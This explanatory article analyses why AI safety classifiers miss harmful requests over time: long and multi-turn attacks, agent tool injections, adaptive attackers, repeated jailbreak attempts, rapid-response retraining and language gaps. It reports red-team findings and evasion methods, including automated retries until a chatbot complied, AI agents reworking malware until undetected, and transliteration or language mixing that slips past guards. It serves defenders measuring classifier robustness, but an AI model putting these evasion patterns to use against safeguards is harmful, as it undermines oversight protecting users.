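Their preferred design slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average. One odd token is then less likely to set off an alarm, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful sentence. Trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 3.0% of long attacks. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, but its training cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language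 model to write and improve programs, found another design that missed 4.8%.

Failures on multi-turn attacks were harder to fix. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks. One likely reason is that only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. An older type of probe, which uses the peak of a running average, missed only 5.4%, but it flagged three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks than most of the probes did, but running it on every prompt costs far more. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest passing uncertain cases from the probe to Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

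Google used these findings when it deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from test sets whose long prompts and conversations are mostly synthetic.

### Agents, tools and retrieved documents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Unlike a chat, its records contain tool descriptions, search results, error messages and code, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Some chat classifiers can't take this material as input. Fomin couldn't run Llama Guard 3 on the tool attacks in InjecAgent because the classifier accepts only alternating messages from a user and an assistant. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 27.4% of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, a kind of attack that Meta hadn't designed it for.

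A general-purpose model with a detection prompt can process any text, but its results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. With a simple prompt, Llama-3.1-8B caught 11% of these hidden injections. When Fomin told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails.

Developers can adapt a chat classifier to agents by running it on one step at a time. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces a guard model for agents, tests chat classifiers this way and counts a whole task as unsafe if the classifier flags any step. Under this rule, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of steps would flag 22% of harmless 50-step tasks if its errors were independent. A classifier that sees only one step at a time can also miss harm that is only apparent from several steps together, such as reading a password file and later sending an email to a stranger.

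Even models that can take in the whole record have mixed results. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested classifiers on individual tool calls from three sets of agent tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, caught 99% of the unsafe calls in the first set, 63% in the second and 44% in the third. ToolSafe's own guard model caught only 53% in the first set but about 78% in each of the other two. An operator who had tested either model on just one set could have badly misjudged how many unsafe calls it would catch in the others.

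*OSGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The difficulty depended mainly on where the danger came from. All the models did fairly well on ordinary actions from an existing benchmark, and one made no errors. But when a detail of the particular task made a normally harmless action unsafe, no model had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) above 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a detection prompt was right on 60.2% of all the actions. Stronger models released since then may do better.

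The reasoning that many models write before they answer is another unfamiliar input. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that they had much more trouble judging this reasoning than prompts or final answers.

Retrieved documents can change a classifier's decision even when they are harmless. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) proposes a measure called the flip rate, which is how often a classifier's decision changes when a tester adds harmless documents to the same request. The documents don't change the correct decision, so if the classifier's decision changes, one of its two decisions must be wrong. An operator can therefore compute the flip rate on live requests without labels. However, the flip rate does not count requests that the classifier misses both with and without the documents.

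### New definitions of harm

Some inputs are unfamiliar because the classifier never learned to treat them as harmful. When Fomin left HarmBench and AdvBench out of the training data one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their requests on average. When he left out both, so that the training data had no plain harmful requests, it caught 44.6%. But leaving out all jailbreaks or all hidden injections lowered the share caught by at most a point more than leaving out single datasets did.

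A guard model trained on one policy can also fail under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image classifiers under each of five policy levels and tested them under all five. With ordinary fine-tuning on the first level, the model learned to call every image safe and scored 0% on the other levels. A model trained on the same data with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did better on the other levels.

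According to *Shieldstral* (2026), most guard models still use a fixed list of harms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4 applies the list it was trained on unless the operator replaces it. An operator who changes a service's written rules but forgets to replace the list will keep enforcing Meta's definitions. The Shieldstral model instead takes the operator's question about a piece of content and returns a score for the answer "yes". In its developers' own evaluation, it reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test with finely divided categories.

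Rewriting the list may not be enough for a different type of harm. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that guard models for agents mostly check for forbidden actions, such as sending a secret key to an outside service. An agent can also cause harm by leaving out a required step, such as backing up files before deleting them. Every action in the record may then be acceptable, so such a classifier has nothing to flag.

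### From datasets to a live service

None of these studies followed one service over time. Google's linear probe, which missed 99% of long attacks, would have missed nearly all of them from its first day of use. Such a weakness causes a silent loss of accuracy only if harmful traffic shifts toward the inputs the classifier misses, for example after a service raises its limit on prompt length or lets its chatbot read email.

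The arithmetic is the same as for the users who switched to new slang. If a share m of harmful requests is of the new kind, and recall on the rest stays at 95%, then

overall recall = (1 − m) × 0.95 + m × (recall on the new kind)

The table applies this to the invented service, using recall figures from the studies above. Those figures come from different classifiers, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale.

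| New kind of input | Recall on it | Share of harmful requests that brings overall recall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, Google's linear probe | 1% | 16% |
| Professional pretexts, Qwen3Guard | 29–36% | 23–26% |
| HarmBench requests, Fomin's probe | 43% | 29% |
| Email attacks, Fomin's probe | 71% | 64% |
| Multi-turn attacks, Google's rolling-window probe | 74% | 71% |

A drop from 95% to 80% therefore requires either very low accuracy on unfamiliar input or a large change in traffic. Traffic on most services probably changes more gradually than it would in a switch from one research dataset to another, and an operator that trains on its own traffic starts with more relevant examples than Fomin had. For these reasons, the loss may be smaller in practice than in the studies.

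The loss may also be larger than this. Fomin points out that his method understates the loss when the datasets resemble one another, and researchers often build theirs in similar ways. A live service may receive formats that appear in no public dataset. The share m may also grow quickly, because attackers can look for a kind of input the classifier misses and then send their requests in that form. Tests on fixed datasets leave this out.

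## What changes when the people being filtered adapt?

People who send harmful requests find out which ones a classifier blocks, so they can reword those and reuse or share the wordings that pass. Ordinary drift lacks this feedback: new slang spreads whether or not the classifier recognizes it, so it may lower recall, raise it or leave it unchanged. Attackers' changes mostly lower recall because attackers keep the wordings that pass, and over time harmful traffic gathers where the classifier is weakest.

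Suppose 1,000 people each send the invented service one harmful request a day, and none gives up. On the first day the classifier catches 950 requests and misses 50. The 50 successful senders reuse their wording the next day and get through again. The other 950 write something new, and the classifier misses 5% of those requests, or about 48. If this continues, recall on day n is 0.95^n, which is 90% on the second day and 77% on the fifth. If each successful sender also gives a working wording to one blocked sender a day, recall falls to 67% by the third day.

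The classifier still catches 95% of untried wordings throughout, so a test on fresh examples would not reveal the decline. Real attackers often give up, and operators ban some of them, so the actual decline would probably be slower.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods designed for drift don't cover people adapting to a classifier, because they allow for data that changes over time but not for changes that depend on the classifier itself.

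### Repeated attempts

If each variant of a request has a probability p of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of n variants passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Chance that one variant passes | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
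| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A program can easily make a thousand attempts, which would be a lot for a person typing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times story published in The Indian Express, describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that looks for dangerous flaws in AI systems. After a chatbot refused a request, their software sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied.

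The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which is wrong in two ways. Variants of one request resemble each other, so a classifier that catches the first will often catch the rest. Suppose one attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do. On average, 1% of variants still pass, but only 1% of attackers succeed even after 100 attempts. But attackers also learn from their failures. If an attacker's chance of passing starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.8%.

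Each attempt also puts the attacker at risk if the operator acts on flagged requests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker who incurs a penalty when detected, which can represent the loss of future chances to attack. If the invented service banned every account after five flagged requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed with 4.9% of accounts. The attacker would need 14 accounts for an even chance of success, so the ban helps only if new accounts are difficult to open.

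### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes, but each change to the item reduces that gain. A spammer, for example, won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

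Their classifier was naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam, which adds up the evidence from each word:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks an email if this sum exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the sum below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a successful delivery is worth. Suppose each innocent word added to an email costs 1 unit and lowers the sum by 0.5, and a delivery is worth 20 units. If an email exceeds the threshold by 3, the spammer needs to add only 7 words, so he adds them and the email gets through. If it exceeds the threshold by 12, he would need to add 25 words, which would cost more than the delivery is worth, so he leaves the email unchanged and the filter blocks it.

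The filter can then take the spammer's strategy into account. For each email it receives, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into that email, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ received | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would change into x′

Once spammers adapt to the filter, an email that falls just below the spam threshold because it contains several innocent words looks suspicious, since a spammer trying to evade the filter would write one like it.

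Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer valued each delivery at 20 units.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
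| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter's recall fell from 80% to zero when the spammer could add words. It wrongly flagged two legitimate emails with or without the added words. Because one message in six was spam, total flags fell from 389 to two, a drop that would warn anyone monitoring them. With a classifier for rare harms, the number of flags doesn't provide that warning.

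The team also trained the filters on this collection and tested them on a second one, to imitate drift without an adversary. They left the overall frequency of spam out of the calculation because it differed between the two collections. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. In this experiment, a change of subject matter did far less damage than a spammer who knew the filter.

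The spammer in the experiment knew the first filter completely, and the second filter knew the spammer's exact penalty for each change. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice but think each side can make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to evade it. They found efficient methods for simple linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the filter can't know so much about the spammer either. The second filter's excellent results are therefore a best case for the defender, especially since the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed.

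### The long record in spam and malware

By 2004, spammers and the engineers who built spam filters had already adapted to each other several times. According to Dalvi and colleagues, naive Bayes filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers modified the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers switched to new ones. The only remedy in use was to keep rebuilding the filters by hand.

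When the team simulated repeated rounds in which the spammer could only add words, the two sides never settled into a stable state. Words the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the retrained model stopped treating them as signs of a legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and the next model counted them as signs of legitimacy again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. A filter retrained only on the latest traffic can therefore become vulnerable to an old trick again by the time attackers return to it, which is a good reason to keep old attacks in the training data.

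Malware authors have the same incentive to rewrite whatever security software detects, and some have now automated the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. The agents modified and rebuilt any detected malware until it passed, then prepared it for use. New detection rules used to slow attackers down because people had to rework the malware themselves. Anthropic argues that AI shifts the burden back to defenders, and that capable attackers could, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can write them. It gives no figures for how quickly the group's malware escaped detection. The group was evading conventional security products rather than AI safety classifiers, but the same method would work against any classifier whose verdicts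 an attacker can observe.

### Fixed tests and attackers who respond

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test, usually against another classifier or an earlier version of the same one. The developer may well have trained on similar attacks. The test also gives every attack equal weight, although an attacker who finds one that works will use it again and ignore the rest. A classifier therefore usually blocks a larger share of the attacks in a fixed set than of those from people who adapt to it.

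According to the safeguards report that Anthropic published in May 2025, the company tested a set of classifiers before release by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. This produced about 10,000 test examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. But testers who could choose their own approach found several ways to extract information the classifiers were supposed to block. Most of the answers they got were much worse than those from an unprotected model, and Anthropic says it had effective fixes for the weaknesses.

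The two results are compatible. If 99.7% of the examples failed, about 30 succeeded, and an attacker needs only one. Even if attempts succeeded or failed independently, someone whose variants passed 0.3% of the time would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 231 attempts.

Success in Anthropic's earlier public challenge depended heavily on persistence. Participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader. A fixed test set can't reproduce this process, because each new version of a prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

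These participants had an advantage over real attackers because a grader told them whether their answers were correct. But Anthropic says the classifiers it deployed in the product were smaller and aimed for a lower false positive rate, so they may have been easier to get past than the ones the participants faced.

### What expert hours measure

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

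The comparison shows real progress, but it doesn't follow one classifier over time, and the two figures measure somewhat different things. The testers defeated the first system with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent a new one for the second. The expert hours needed therefore depend on what other attackers have published as well as on the safeguards. If someone had posted the new attack online, the next person might have needed only minutes to use it.

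The figures also vary greatly with the kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes the improvements mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards. In a public attack competition, the models' general ability explained about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

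A more recent test had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The earlier test, which took seven hours, concerned biology, so the two times aren't enough to tell whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker.

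AISI's experts can have much better access than an ordinary attacker. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so they could test others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer to get past the safeguards, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. AISI also warns that it measures only whether the model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

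Davies says his team has found more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress over the past two years. A test result measured in expert hours therefore applies only to the day of the test.

### Rapid response

The defender can adapt too. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect examples of an attack that got through.
2. Have a language model write many variations on them.
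3. Retrain the classifier on the variations together with older data.
4. Check that the new classifier still catches old attacks and doesn't flag many more harmless requests.
5. Deploy it.

Variations matter because a classifier trained on a single example may learn only its exact wording, which the attacker can easily change.

Anthropic tested this procedure on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variations on the older half, trained the classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need six attempts for an even chance of success at the 11% rate and 131 at the 0.53% rate.

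Splitting the data by date is better than shuffling it, because the classifier is tested on attacks newer than its training examples. But the people who wrote those newer prompts were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the retrained one, so 0.53% is the success rate just after an update, before attackers adapt again.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although Anthropic says deployment can add days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of questions on test sets such as GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks that more harmless biology examples in the training data would correct this. The classifier it trained after the Fable 5 bypass in 2026 also flagged more harmless requests. If every repair adds some false positives, an operator that responds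 quickly to attacks has to spend time removing them afterwards.

In the same 2025 report, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, states that the company hadn't learned of any public universal jailbreak for these classifiers since May 2025. Its contractors hadn't found any in private forums either, though Anthropic concedes that they may not have got into the right ones.

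Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks its own testers and outside researchers reported privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". By then it had fixed all but the most recent. Retraining a classifier takes 40 minutes, but that is evidently a small part of fixing a jailbreak. Someone also has to understand the attack, decide how much inconvenience to harmless users is acceptable and test the result. For major changes, Anthropic now has outside testers attack the new classifier before it goes into use.

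Rapid response also starts only when the operator learns of an attack. Anthropic had hoped that its offline classifiers would find jailbreaks in the logs, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". It therefore depends more on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. But many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, and Anthropic thinks that a fix for one may therefore block others that nobody has reported.

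### Retraining on the classifier's own decisions

Collecting and labelling attacks is slow, so an operator may be tempted to retrain on recent traffic with the classifier's own decisions as labels. This takes little work and keeps the training data up to date, but it also teaches the new classifier the old one's mistakes. Once the invented service's recall has fallen to 80%, its classifier labels 200 harmful requests a day as harmless, and retraining this way would use those labels as if they were correct.

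Suppose 100 harmful requests a day use a new kind of wording, and the classifier catches 40 of them more or less at random. A new model trained on the classifier's decisions, if it can't distinguish those 40 from the other 60, will give all 100 a score of about 0.4, because 40% of them were labeled harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag none. If the old classifier had caught 60, the new one would score them all at about 0.6 and flag every one. Retraining on the classifier's own decisions can therefore improve recall on requests it usually gets right, but it makes the classifier worse on the kinds it usually gets wrong, which are the ones attackers concentrate on.

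The operator may not notice, because test labels taken from the same logs contain the same error. A new classifier that copied every decision of the old one would have a measured recall of 100% but a true recall of 80%. In each round of a simulation, Dalvi and colleagues trained a new model on their filter's outputs, and it performed almost as well as the filter. Copying did little harm there because the filter was usually right.

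If people check only the flagged requests, the new classifier would learn to flag fewer harmless requests, but it would still learn that the harmful requests the old one missed are harmless.

The labels for missed attacks have to come from somewhere other than the classifier. Anthropic gets some of them from its bug bounty, where outside testers use special accounts to try to get answers to a set list of harmful questions. The company knows what the testers are trying to do, so it can label an attempt as harmful even if the classifier let it through.

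## Why do classifiers miss more in some languages, and why is it overlooked?

Classifiers often catch fewer harmful requests in languages other than English, mainly because their developers had little good training data in those languages. An operator who tests only in English can't see the difference. Many ordinary users write in other languages, and an attacker whose request is blocked in English can translate it and try again.

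*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain et al., 2025) tested a classifier called DuoGuard on several collections of toxic text. It caught 93.7% of the English examples, 74.2% of the Portuguese, 9.3% of the Thai and 0.7% of the Ukrainian. The collections differ in content as well as language, so language may not explain the whole gap. Even so, DuoGuard caught too little of the Ukrainian text to be useful to a service with Ukrainian users.

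### Too few examples, most of them translated

Labelled harmful requests are scarce in most languages, so a classifier has to apply what it learned from one language to others. This can work well. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) grouped 100 languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained a classifier on 13 of them and tested it on 11 others for which little data exists. The larger version had an average F1 of 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in the 11 new languages.

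Training on a related language helps most. A version trained only on Hindi had an F1 score of 86.1% on Sindhi, slightly better than one trained on Sindhi itself. On a group of six Indic languages, training on Hindi gave 86.3% and training on Chinese gave 82.7%. These are the developers' own tests, and F1 doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms.

Both the training data and most of the test data in other languages were machine translations from English. This is common because translation is much cheaper than finding and labelling original examples. But according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, translation models tend to turn a terse, slang-filled request into a polished formal sentence. A classifier trained on such sentences may not recognise the request when a real user types it.

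Translating harmful text causes further problems. HaloGuard's developers usually lost 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language because the translation model refused to translate them. One refusal, written in Swahili, got past an English-language filter and into the data as a harmless example. The developers also had a second model check whether each translation kept the harmful intent, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. They turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the languages with the least data also had the weakest quality control.

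Translated tests can hide these faults because they contain the same formal prose as the training data. The larger CREST model scored only 56.8% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test set that people collected rather than translated. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result illustrates the limits of translated data. But the test also covers different content, and some other classifiers did poorly on it too.

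Local rules and customs also affect how much classifiers miss. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write about 20,000 test items directly in 13 language settings, based on AI regulations and policies from each place. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of the simple prohibited requests and wrongly flagged 6% of the simple harmless ones. It caught only 4% of the prohibited requests when they were disguised as professional enquiries that mentioned local institutions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each item, caught 94% of the simple prohibited requests and 72% of the disguised ones, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the simple harmless requests.

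These figures pool all the languages, including English, so they don't measure a language gap. Some of the rules concern how companies develop AI, and most guard models weren't trained to enforce such rules. The model that had access to the rules did much better, which suggests that unfamiliar rules account for many of the misses, although its larger size may also have helped. Zhao and colleagues tested their own classifier against the others, and it did best overall.

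### Tokenisers

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary mostly contains sequences common in the text used to build it, so a common English word may be a single token, while a word of the same length in a rarer language may be split into five or six fragments that mean little on their own. Some tokenisers split characters missing from their vocabulary into individual bytes. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses three bytes for each Amharic or Burmese character, so a ten-character word could become 30 tokens.

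Fragmented text also fills the classifier's input sooner. HaloGuard's training examples have a limit of 1,200 tokens. If a 500-token English message needs three times as many tokens in another language, the translation doesn't fit.

There is little evidence that splitting words into many pieces lowers accuracy. Of the 11 new languages, the larger CREST model had its lowest average score on Icelandic, which Bansal and Mishra attribute to the tokeniser breaking the language's complex word forms into many pieces. But the model scored higher on Georgian and Sinhala, which have their own scripts, than on Icelandic, which uses the Latin alphabet, so an unusual script isn't always a handicap. Isolating the effect of the tokeniser would require training the same classifier with two different tokenisers and comparing the results.

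### Code-switching and Latin spelling

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages within one message or conversation. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reviews 327 studies and finds that multilingual models do worse on mixed text than on text in one language, mainly because their training data contains little mixed text. It lists safety among the areas researchers have barely explored.

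People who mix languages often change the spelling too, for instance by writing Hindi or Bangla in Latin letters. HaloGuard's training data largely leaves out both. Its developers told the translation model to write Hindi only in its native script, and each translated example is in a single language. They acknowledge that the classifier only partly covers mixtures such as Hindi and English.

Writing a language in Latin letters instead of its native script seems to make guard models miss more unsafe prompts than mixing it with English does. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested guard models on Bangla prompts in native script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. Writing the prompts in Latin letters raised PolyGuard's miss rate on unsafe prompts from 32.7% to 60.4%, and IndicGuard's from 30.3% to 62.9%.

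The team also trained separate classifiers on each form of writing. One trained on mixed text had a macro-F1 of 81.2% on native script but 42.9% on Latin spelling. One trained on Latin spelling scored 80.2% on Latin spelling but 44.7% on native script. A developer therefore can't assume that Bangla training data covers Bangla typed in Latin letters.

Simply mixing languages can also get requests past a classifier. *Going PLACES* (2026) took code-switched prompts for image generators and translated the non-English parts into English. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts only after translation. It flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in either form, so mixing languages let through more than a fifth of those it would have flagged in English.

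Better training data can close much of this gap. On a public set of code-switched attacks, Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 53.1% for DuoGuard, 76.9% for Llama Guard 3, 90.6% for PolyGuard and 92.5% for their own larger model. PolyGuard was trained on real multilingual conversations as well as translations, and Kumar and colleagues found that this combination made it more robust to text that mixes languages.

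A tester needs matched versions of each message to find out whether the errors come from mixing languages or from the second language itself. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares labelled English examples with Tamil-English and all-Tamil versions of the same messages. Operators are unlikely to get a quick warning from live traffic, because drift alarms are slow to fire on code-switched text.

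### When the script itself looks harmful

A classifier can also make the opposite error and treat a language as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's developers first translated only their harmful examples, so nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. The classifier learned this pattern and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The developers then translated harmless examples too. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as their own results for the smaller HaloGuard model show:

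| Language group | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 22.1% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 98.6% | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 98.0% | 22.9% | 27.7% |
| European and Semitic | 99.0% | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 94.2% | 68.5% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 91.3% | 62.7% | 30.1% |

The classifier wrongly flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian language groups. The larger model, with five times as many parameters, still wrongly flagged 60.7% and 52.6%, respectively. The developers compare these rates with an English rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks, but the English rate of 22.1% in the same table seems a fairer comparison. Judged against 22.1%, the classifier flags harmless prompts about as often in most other languages as in English, but far more often in the Indic and Southeast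 Asian groups.

The developers blame the small share of harmful examples in those two groups. This explanation doesn't fit their own figures, because every other non-English group in the table has an even smaller share. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause misses than false alarms. The cause may be the quality of the harmless examples, which the developers also propose to improve.

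### The same prompts in different languages

Matched prompts give a better measure of the language gap than separate collections. Kumar and colleagues compared classifiers on the English and non-English parts of several benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores on two of these benchmarks, MultiJail and XSafety.

| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
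|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91.2% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| DuoGuard | 89.2% | 41.8% | 61.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9% | 78.1% | 60.8% | 25.7% |
| PolyGuard | 93.9% | 86.4% | 72.1% | 35.3% |

MD-Judge is 11 points better than Llama Guard 3 on the English part of MultiJail, but 40 points worse in the other languages. An operator who compared them only in English would choose MD-Judge. English results are therefore not enough to choose the best classifier for a multilingual service.

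Kumar and colleagues also released their own benchmark, with 29,000 samples in 17 languages. PolyGuard scores an F1 of 87.1% on it for detecting harmful requests, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. HaloGuard's developers report 86.1% for their smaller model and 88.0% for the larger one. Nearly all the samples are translations, but people who checked a selection rated the translation quality highly and mostly gave the translation the same safety label as the original.

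In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language more strictly. They tested guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. They took 1,220 labelled steps, 352 of them unsafe, and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The correct label for each step stayed the same.

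The effects were much smaller than in the PolyGuard comparison, and they tended to depend on the guard's size:

- Small guards missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest drop in recall, 7.4 points in Amharic, or about 26 of the 352 unsafe steps.
- Some mid-sized guards blocked more harmless actions. Nemotron 3.5 30B's false positive rate rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 in Amharic.
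- The strongest models changed by about one point at most. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same decisions in every language, and also when it didn't receive the request at all.

Rewording the requests in English changed fewer decisions than translating them did, so the language mattered more than the exact wording. Some requests were affected much more than the average. The guard TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for one request before it was translated into Turkish and 92% afterward. Many of the changed decisions came where the agent's own notes repeated the request in English, so the guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between the two languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that an evaluation in English would not reveal the extra misses or the extra false alarms.

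### Is it the language, the prompt or the model?

A model may fail on a Swahili prompt because it handles Swahili badly, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or because the model is weak in general. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They tested chatbots' own refusals, not separate classifiers.

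They ran 315 prompts in ten languages through 61 configurations of models from five companies and collected 1.9 million responses. They then estimated

P(safe response) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ is its adjustment for the language. The opposing terms are β, the difficulty of the prompt in English; γ, the general difficulty of the language; and τ, any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. α measures how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

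Suppose α = 1, θ = 2, and β and δ are zero. In English, where γ and τ are also zero, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to 82%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in that language, with τ = 1, it falls to 62%. If we compared only failure rates, we would attribute the whole drop to the language.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, so the results don't support a simple rule that models are less safe in rarer languages. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues found confusion about the request in only 2.2% of the responses they checked, which suggests that Grok didn't seem safer in Bengali just because it failed to understand the requests.

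Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few serious mistranslations had a large effect. In one, a question about how to "hot-wire" a car became one about warming it up. Native speakers examined 30 of the most extreme cases that had perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

Classifiers may behave differently from the main model because their developers train them separately, often on much less data. But the study still means that an operator can't assume the main model's refusals will make up for a classifier's misses in another language, or that the refusals will be worse there, so it has to measure both the misses and the refusals in that language.

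### How a changing language mix lowers recall

A change in the language mix lowers recall in the same way as a shift toward new kinds of input, even if the classifier performs as well as before in each language. Suppose the invented service's classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English and 60% in other languages. The table shows what happens as more of the harmful requests arrive in other languages:

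| Harmful requests in other languages | Overall recall | Missed per day | Total flags per day | Recall on an English test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 85 | 5,910 | 95% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 155 | 5,840 | 95% |

Misses rise by 82%, but total flags fall by only 1.2%, which is less than they normally vary by chance from day to day. If the share reached 43%, overall recall would be 80%.

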